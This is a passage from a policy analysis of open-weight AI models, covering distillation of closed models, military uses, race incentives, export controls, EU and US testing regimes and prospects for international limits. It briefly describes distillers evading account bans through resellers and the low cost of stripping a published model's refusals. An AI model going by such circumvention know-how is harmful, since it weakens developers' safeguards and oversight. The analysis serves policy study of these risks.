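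The accusation against Kimi K3 illustrates the difficulty. On 22 July Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build it (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Fable 5 had gone on sale on 9 June, but because of the suspension, customers had been able to use it for only about three and a half weeks in total. Moonshot could have used its outputs in the last stage of training, but hardly in the long phase that produced the base model. It could have used outputs from earlier Claude models for longer.

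Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because Chinese progress depends partly on American models and distilling at scale takes chips. The second reason seems weaker, because Claude generates the answers on American servers and the company copying it needs chips only to train on them. If distillation lets a company catch up with fewer chips of its own, chip controls alone achieve less than their supporters hope.

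### Why closing the weights does not stop distillation

All the campaigns Anthropic describes targeted closed models. A company that sells a model's answers to millions of people cannot easily tell which customers are using them to train a rival. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese companies went through resellers. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation with ordinary requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Developers can also buy records of other people's conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct requests.

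A company can make distillation more expensive. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had helped distillers draw out Claude's reasoning. It also limited suspicious accounts and began charging for some blocked requests. It reported that distillers now had 90% to 99% less data to harvest, which means they would need 10 to 100 times as many requests to collect the same amount. But even a 99% cut, if it applied evenly to Alibaba's traffic, would leave Alibaba with the equivalent of about 16,000 exchanges a day. Zhou adds that Anthropic wants other American companies to adopt similar defences, since distillers could otherwise move to a less protected model.

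Publishing the weights would make distillation even easier. The copier would need no accounts and could see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which is more informative than the single word it outputs. Keeping the weights closed therefore slows distillation somewhat. To stop it, the developer would also have to withhold the service, and then it could not sell access to the model.

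### What armed forces gain from open weights

Open weights suit an army for the same reasons they suit a bank or clinic. An army can run an open model on an isolated network, such as a ship's, train it on secret documents and use it in a war without the developer's consent. NTIA lists possible uses including recognising targets, processing signals and coordinating swarms of drones.

These advantages matter less to a country whose own companies will cooperate, because a developer can install a closed model on a military network. In the most prominent reported use of a language model in war, Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, reportedly helped the American military choose targets in Iran in 2026. The military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Remler argues that no company in China can refuse the army, so the army could use Chinese models even if their developers kept them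 closed. Open models probably most benefit countries without a strong developer of their own and those that American companies refuse to supply.

The best-documented Chinese case involves an American model, Meta's Llama. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had used an early version of it to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. Meta said the use was unauthorised and the model outdated. More recent Chinese examples rely on Chinese models. Remler describes procurement records that show growing military demand for models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, including for intelligence work. Beihang University, which does research for the army, has filed patents for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms respond to small, slow aircraft. According to leaked documents, the company GoLaxy used DeepSeek in influence campaigns aimed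 at Hong Kong and Taiwan and worked with a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare.

In November 2024, the American company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 adapted for military planning and intelligence. Meta had just changed its policy to let American defence agencies and their contractors use its models, and soon extended this permission to some allies.

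Among third countries, Russia is the clearest case. Ukraine has linked Russian military hackers to malware that used Alibaba's Qwen. France's armed forces ministry has signed an agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. Mistral has both open and closed models, so the agreement alone does not show that French forces use open weights.

These cases show strong interest in military uses of open models but give little evidence of results. Patents describe ideas, tenders describe what an army wants to buy, and company announcements are meant to sell products. Remler thinks today's models are useful for analysing intelligence and planning logistics but not yet for controlling weapons, partly because large models need too much power to run on board and because enemies jam communications. Smaller, compressed models may change that. NTIA wrote in 2024 that the extra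 military risk from open models was unknown, and public evidence since then gives little indication of its size.

### A game-theoretic model of who publishes

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models the choice between open and closed release as a game whose players are companies or countries. Each player has a position that measures its scientific progress. A player that publishes gains from outside contributors and a better reputation, but its rivals gain too. Each player wants the largest possible lead over its best rival, or the smallest possible gap if it is behind, so it publishes only if doing so improves its own position more than its best rival's.

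Suppose three developers have capability scores of 100, 95 and 80. If the leader published its model, it would gain 4 points, the second developer 6 and the third 12. The leader's advantage over the second would shrink from 5 points to 3, so it would keep its model closed. If the third developer published instead, it would also gain 4 points, but the others would gain only 1 each because they would learn little from a weaker model. The third developer would then trail the leader by 17 points instead of 20, so it would publish.

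This fits the pattern of recent years, in which OpenAI and Anthropic have led and kept their models closed, while the Chinese companies behind them have published theirs. It also implies that Chinese developers would have less reason to publish if they took the lead. In the example, private and public interests conflict. Mladenovic and colleagues measure the benefit to society by everyone's total progress. The leader's release would add 22 points to that total and the third developer's only 6, but only the third developer publishes.

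However, the measure counts all progress as good, including progress on dangerous abilities. The game also has no variable for safety or for how hard each player works. It can help explain who publishes, but it cannot show whether publication speeds up the race.

### Whether openness speeds up the race

Open models reduce what a company can earn from being ahead. If a new closed model earned $5 billion a month until a free model matched it, a one-year lead would bring in $60 billion and a four-month lead $20 billion. A company that expected the shorter lead would not spend $30 billion on the model. But it would have a reason to release the next model sooner, because its income depends on staying ahead. Open models have stayed within months of the frontier since 2023, and spending on AI chips has kept growing very fast. Open models have therefore not visibly slowed spending, though it might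 have grown even faster without them.

Governments may react differently from companies. A commenter in the online discussion *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* suggests that a government far behind might give up on catching up until an open model brings its researchers close to the frontier and makes the effort seem worthwhile. The commenter had China in mind, but Chinese releases have also alarmed the United States. After Kimi K3's release, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the model had compressed a year of policy debate into one news cycle. In June David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

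A short lead can also leave too little time for safety work. A developer with a six-month lead can spend three months on extra tests and still be first, but one with a two-month lead cannot. In a 2017 passage quoted in *Unbundling AI Openness*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that openness could make winning the race incompatible with using any safety method that causes delay. In his paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he nevertheless judged the short-term effects of openness mostly beneficial.

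A developer might accept that delay if it expected to lose little by finishing second. If developers expect rivals to catch up within months of the first AGI and share in the benefits, being overtaken is tolerable and there is less reason to hurry. If they expect whoever builds AGI first to gain permanent control, even a two-month lead is worth almost any risk, and open release mainly leaves the leader with less time for safety work.

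## What governments can still control

A government that wants to slow AI development or limit misuse can act at six points, from the sale of chips to the use of a finished model. Open release weakens the later controls much more than the earlier ones.

| Point of control | What open release leaves intact | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and training | Power over who can train the next large model | The need to start from scratch, for anyone who builds on published weights |
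| Testing before release | The chance to find dangers in advance | The chance to fix every copy afterwards |
| The decision to release | The power to refuse before the upload | The power to change course later |
| Hosting and distribution | Pressure on download sites and cloud companies | Control over private copies |
| Large-scale running | Oversight of big data centres | The developer's records of what the model is doing |
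| Use | Criminal law and rules for public bodies and companies | The developer's ability to notice and ban a user |

### Chips and training

Training a model takes the same chips whether or not the developer publishes it. Epoch AI estimates that training V4-Pro took roughly 10^25 operations. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, that would take about 3,200 chips three months. At 2 kilowatts per chip, they would draw about 6 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres can supply. By the same method, GPT-5 would have taken about 22,500 chips and 45 megawatts, and Grok 4 about 160,000 chips and 320 megawatts. The largest closed training runs are therefore much easier to detect than a run like V4-Pro's.

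Governments have more influence over the supply of chips. The American Action Forum, a think tank, cites industry figures showing that the United States, Europe and Japan create 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

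The Commerce Department's Entity List, the main American blacklist, requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling to a listed company, and licences are hard to get. Listing a developer can deprive it of chips, but it doesn't stop the developer from publishing models or anyone else from downloading them. Zhipu was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Officials have also considered listing Moonshot. Zhou found that by mid-October they had listed nobody over distillation.

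Open release also lets a company skip the most expensive part of training by improving a published model, much as Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on an existing base. A rule on training from scratch would miss this unless it also covered large runs of further training.

### Testing before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for developing or publishing models.

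*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the order with a rejected draft from May that allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The length matters if agencies use the time to protect their own systems. By Commey's formula for a defender-first window, defenders who need three months on average would finish before adversaries found a substitute about 57% of the time with 90 days, 27% with 30 and 14% with 14.

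Officials presented the resulting framework to companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said that it would not apply to open-weight models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that American open models were outside the review but might face it later if their abilities advanced sharply. The Chinese news site Guancha, citing Bloomberg, reported that Chinese open models were also outside the review. The White House had no plans to publish the text of the framework.

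The framework's exemption for open models probably seemed harmless at the time, since they still trailed the best closed models at hacking. Ten days later, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. The exemption leaves out models that nobody can recall, so the framework mainly covers those that their developers can still correct or withdraw. If the aim was to spare weak open models, a capability threshold would have done so without also exempting strong ones.

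The US government has more influence over closed developers than one would expect from a voluntary arrangement. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest closed models, and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Washington has no such relationship with Moonshot or DeepSeek. But if a Chinese company sells access to a model before publishing the weights, foreign governments can at least test it during that time.

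Amodei had wanted mandatory tests for both open and closed models, but according to Guancha almost the whole American industry opposed him. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of its approval. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Such a body could update its tests faster than Congress could change a law, but the companies it tested would also have a lot of influence over the tests.

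### The EU's partial exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act requires every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Most must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt from these last two requirements if they release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and basic information about it.

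Under the European Commission's 2025 guidance, a model doesn't qualify for the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires large users to buy a separate licence. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open therefore probably don't qualify, while a model under the MIT licence could.

The exemption also ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate smaller models on other grounds. Epoch AI estimates that training V4-Pro took almost exactly that many operations. The developer of a systemic-risk model has to evaluate it, test it against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, whether or not the weights are public. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever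 is higher.

This is the strictest of the three systems for open models, but two of its duties depend on abilities that an open developer lacks. The developer will not see most incidents, because other people run the model. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but the order wouldn't affect copies on private machines. A company with no staff or assets in Europe might ignore both the fine and the order. Özcan and colleagues note that the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act therefore encourages open developers to focus on safeguards before release and warning users about risks.

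People who modify an open model also mostly escape the rules. Someone who modifies a model substantially can become its legal provider, but the Commission's guidance sets the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used in the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could remove GLM-5.3's refusals for about $1,200. At $2.50 an hour, that pays for 480 hours on an H100, or about 7 × 10^20 operations, which is almost 5,000 times less than the threshold. Regulators can therefore use a computing-power threshold to identify companies that build new models, but not people who make an existing model more dangerous.

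### The decision to release

A government can stop an open release only if it has authority over the developer and acts before the upload. The United States has no general law that would let it do so, and its export rules are a poor substitute because they generally don't cover software and technology already published. A Biden administration rule from January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but excluded open ones. The Trump administration abandoned it that May.

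The order that took Anthropic's best models offline in June 2026 was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model, according to Lawfare, a website on law and security. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. Sending weights abroad looks much more like an export, but publishing them to everyone may take them outside the rules. A ban could also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the right to free speech protects source code, but it is unsettled whether it also protects weights.

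China's approach is almost the reverse of the American order, which targeted foreigners' online access to models. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) explains that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

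The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

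Beijing could later tighten the simplified licensing for a single, particularly dangerous model. It would have to do so before the model was published, because once it was published, the exemption for public technology would apply.

### Two proposals for deciding what to release

Özcan and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both want developers to choose among several kinds of release according to risk.

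In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues proposed that developers publish a model only if they have good evidence that its risks are manageable. Developers would first test what the model could do in specific scenarios, such as helping to make a chemical weapon. The researchers suggest borrowing the UK AI Security Institute's safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a system's safety to evidence. Most models could still be open. A riskier model with clear scientific value would go only to approved researchers, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could use it in a closed environment without downloading the weights. Some models might never be safe enough for any form of open access.

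Under the proposal by Özcan and colleagues, public AI safety institutes would write the tests and thresholds with experts on weapons and infrastructure, because formal international standards take too long. Governments and security agencies would enforce them. But the proposal doesn't give any particular authority the power to refuse a release. The EU's AI Office comes closest, but it can act only within the AI Act.

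The framework that Tse and colleagues published in 2026 is more detailed about testing. Developers should simulate what an attacker could do by retraining the model or editing its weights, and auditors should have full access to its internals. Developers should also compare the model with existing tools to estimate its marginal risk. A model that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive tests, an outside audit and monitoring after release, while one well behind them needs only a simpler evaluation. The results, together with an estimate of how well society could cope with misuse, determine whether the model falls into the green, yellow or red zone.

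As a co-author, Zhipu has publicly accepted tests that could lead it to withhold a model. But enforcement depends mainly on developers' own committees, with hosting sites as a second check. Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to cause harm. They also exclude loss of control from the risks they assess because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That may be reasonable for today's models, but it would be a serious omission for an AGI, since a developer cannot shut down copies that other people hold.

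Neither proposal would bind a developer that refuses to take part. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction and kept its weights private, while DeepSeek let anyone download its updated R1 for free, though it scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but the two companies didn't use a common test that could have shown whether it was.

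Governments could combine the best parts of the two proposals by requiring Tse and colleagues' tests and giving a public institute the power to delay a release. That power would have to apply only to models above a threshold of ability, so that it didn't delay university projects or small models.

### Hosting and distribution

According to Tse and colleagues, the main remaining points of control after a release are download sites and the companies that deploy models, because they can check customers' identities and watch for misuse. A site like Hugging Face can remove a model or label it as dangerous, but restrictions in the original licence often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Users could also turn to another site, such as ModelScope in China.

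Governments can probably control the use of very large models better through the companies that host them than through download sites. Few people can run a model the size of Kimi K3 at home, so most users have to use a hosting company, which could add filters, keep records and ban abusers. These controls work badly for models small enough to fit on a single graphics card, because users can run them without a host.

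According to Lawfare, the Trump administration has considered an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. More than 230 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Liability would probably push some honest businesses to hosts abroad, without affecting criminals who use their own servers. A narrower rule could require hosts to keep filters on for any model above a certain level of ability, whatever its country of origin.

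### Large-scale running

A million agents might need 250,000 chips, which are harder to overlook than a ministry's two servers. Their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images, and the operator needs a grid connection or its own power plant.

Governments could require data-centre operators to report any customer that uses more than 10,000 chips. This rule would cover the million agents and a national service with 16,500 chips, but not the ministry. Hiding 250,000 chips below the limit would require accounts with at least 26 operators, and few companies own that many chips.

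The operator would still know less than the developer of a closed model. It can see who is paying and how heavily the chips are used, but it may not see which model is running or what the agents are doing. To limit automated AI research, for example, a government would need the right to inspect the work as well as count the chips.

### Use

Breaking into a computer is illegal whether or not the intruder uses AI. In June, Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize cases in which the intruder used AI. Open release doesn't change the law, but it makes offenders harder to find. A joint investigation by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's select committee on China cites break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could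 have records of the attack only if the attacker accessed the model through DeepSeek's own service.

Governments can more easily regulate honest users. In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The aim was to discourage use without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

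Such a rule would be hard to define, because a Chinese model that has been modified enough arguably becomes an American one. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained", and the programming company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. The House committee points out that companies can rename a model and build it into other products, so users may not know which model they are using. Even an American government website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

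Disclosure could still help when someone finds a flaw in a model. If hospitals kept a list of the models inside their software, they would know which systems to fix. For that purpose, the list should cover American models too, and it need not be public.

### Whether open release makes international limits infeasible

Some people conclude that countries can no longer agree on effective limits to AI. Their argument has three premises:

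1. Open release increases the number of people and organisations that a limit must bind.
2. One publisher can undo the restraint of all the others.
3. Running a model is harder to see than training one.

The first premise is true for the use of models. In June, two days after the order against Anthropic, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. If a city can do this, a rule covering everyone who publishes a modified model would have to bind thousands of organisations. But a limit on training more powerful systems would only have to cover the companies with thousands of chips and the staff to use them, nearly all of which are in the United States or China. The number of such companies will grow, because published base models let developers skip the first stage of training, but it should stay small as long as advanced training needs a lot of computing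 power.

The second premise is correct for an ability that a published model already has. Before publication, control depends on how many governments must maintain it, and there are fewer of them than companies that might publish. Suppose six companies each have a 95% chance of withholding a dangerous model. If they decide independently, there is about a 74% chance that all six will withhold it. If the six are in two countries and each government has a 95% chance of stopping all its companies, the figure rises to about 90%. With five such governments it falls to 77%, so every additional country with a capable developer makes an agreement more likely to fail.

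A public release is easy to detect, whereas a state could secretly train a banned system for months. Other countries could respond to a release at once with sanctions, which might deter a company that wants foreign customers. Sanctions wouldn't deter an anonymous employee who uploaded stolen weights, and no penalty would recover the copies already downloaded.

Whether the third premise holds depends on scale. A few servers are much harder to detect than a frontier training run, but the servers needed to run a million agents are easier to detect than the run that produced V4-Pro. How much a limit can achieve therefore depends on the harm. Inspecting data centres will not stop someone from writing a $20 attack with GLM-5.3-Flash. But dangers that require huge numbers of model copies, such as runaway AI research or one state automating its whole army, would still leave large traces.

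Arms control negotiators have faced a similar problem. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. An AI agreement could likewise cover large training runs, the release of the most capable models and very large deployments, without policing every server.

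According to an article on Just Security, a law and security website, export controls can gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI when open models spread innovation around the world. That is plausible, but preventing a rival from catching up is a more ambitious goal than preventing anyone from building or publishing one kind of dangerous system. A rival also has some reason to cooperate on the second goal.

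China and the United States both have hospitals, banks and power grids that criminals could attack with an open model, and neither would gain from an engineered pandemic. China's commerce ministry named misuse as a reason for its draft controls, and Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds. Their shared interest in preventing misuse is strongest in biology. In cyber security, each government also wants its own spies to have good tools, so it may prefer rules that bind only criminals and other countries.

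China and the United States share an interest in limiting misuse, but they may not both accept limits on release. Chinese developers depend on open models to reach foreign customers, while the leading American companies already keep their best models closed. China would give up more, so it would probably ask for something in return, most obviously more chips. Granting that request would weaken export controls on chips, which are the control that works best. China would give up less if the limit covered only models with the most dangerous abilities, because its companies could continue to publish most of their models.

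The argument is therefore right that an international agreement can no longer prevent small-scale misuse of models that are already public. But the argument doesn't rule out limits on the next generation of systems, provided countries agree on them before someone publishes a system they want to restrict.

### Amodei's pacing plan

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes an American law for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company that made a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

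Testing and the power to block training would work for open developers in the United States as well as closed ones. They matter more for open developers, who cannot correct their mistakes later. The wait is harder to enforce once weights are public, because one company could respect it for its own model while another downloaded a published model and used it for AI research. The government could close this gap by applying the wait to any organisation with enough chips to train a frontier system, regardless of who made the model it uses.

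Foreign developers are a bigger problem. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind the best closed models in cyber ability when Moonshot published its weights. If American companies waited 90 days in each of the next two generations and Chinese companies didn't slow down, the Americans would lose six months, which is more than their lead. On Raschka's index of general ability, where the gap was 64 days, a single 90-day wait would erase the lead.

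The real loss would probably be smaller, because open developers learn from the leaders' methods and outputs, and they would have less to copy. Continued chip controls would also slow open developers. But the calculation shows why a national plan could quickly become unpopular if China did nothing similar. The US government might manage one or two waits alone, and could use that time to negotiate.

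### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027, and plans to use that role to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026).

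Independent checks are the measure best suited to open models, if they happen before release and cover versions with the safeguards removed. Disclosure would have to involve more than the developer. DeepSeek might never learn that someone's modified copy had attacked a clinic, but the clinic and any company hosting the copy might know, so they would need somewhere to report it. Human oversight is harder still, because a developer can promise it only for the copies it runs itself. Whoever runs the other copies would have to take on that duty, and a government could check this mainly at large data centres.

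The G20 works by consensus and its declarations don't bind members, so the Compact is likely to be a set of principles. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Britain will therefore be asking others to accept checks that it doesn't yet require at home. Common principles could still be useful if they led to common tests, since many countries could then use one trusted result in their decisions.

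### What third countries could contribute or block

Europe and Japan each account for 24% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, together more than the United States' 41%. South Korea also has leverage through its memory chips. Limits on who can build very large AI systems would be much weaker without these countries' cooperation, so they have reason to demand a say in the terms.

Third countries can also test models themselves, and the United States and China might trust those tests more than each other's. Britain's and Japan's institutes have already tested Chinese open models. Countries that host large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, could require operators to report their biggest customers and admit inspectors. The Emirates don't belong to the G20, so Britain would have to bring them in separately.

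The same countries could undermine an agreement. A country that refused to join could host models that others had banned, rent chips to developers avoiding limits at home, or support its own model publisher. France's cooperation is important because Mistral is based there. Any G20 member could also block wording it disliked.

Some governments would have good reasons to refuse a limit on open release. Allies that lost access to the best closed models in June would lose some of their protection against being cut off again. They would be more likely to accept a limit that applied only to the most dangerous abilities and came with guaranteed access to models for their hospitals and cyber defenders. The guarantee would have to hold even if the US government changed its mind, for example by keeping secure copies of the weights in several allied countries.
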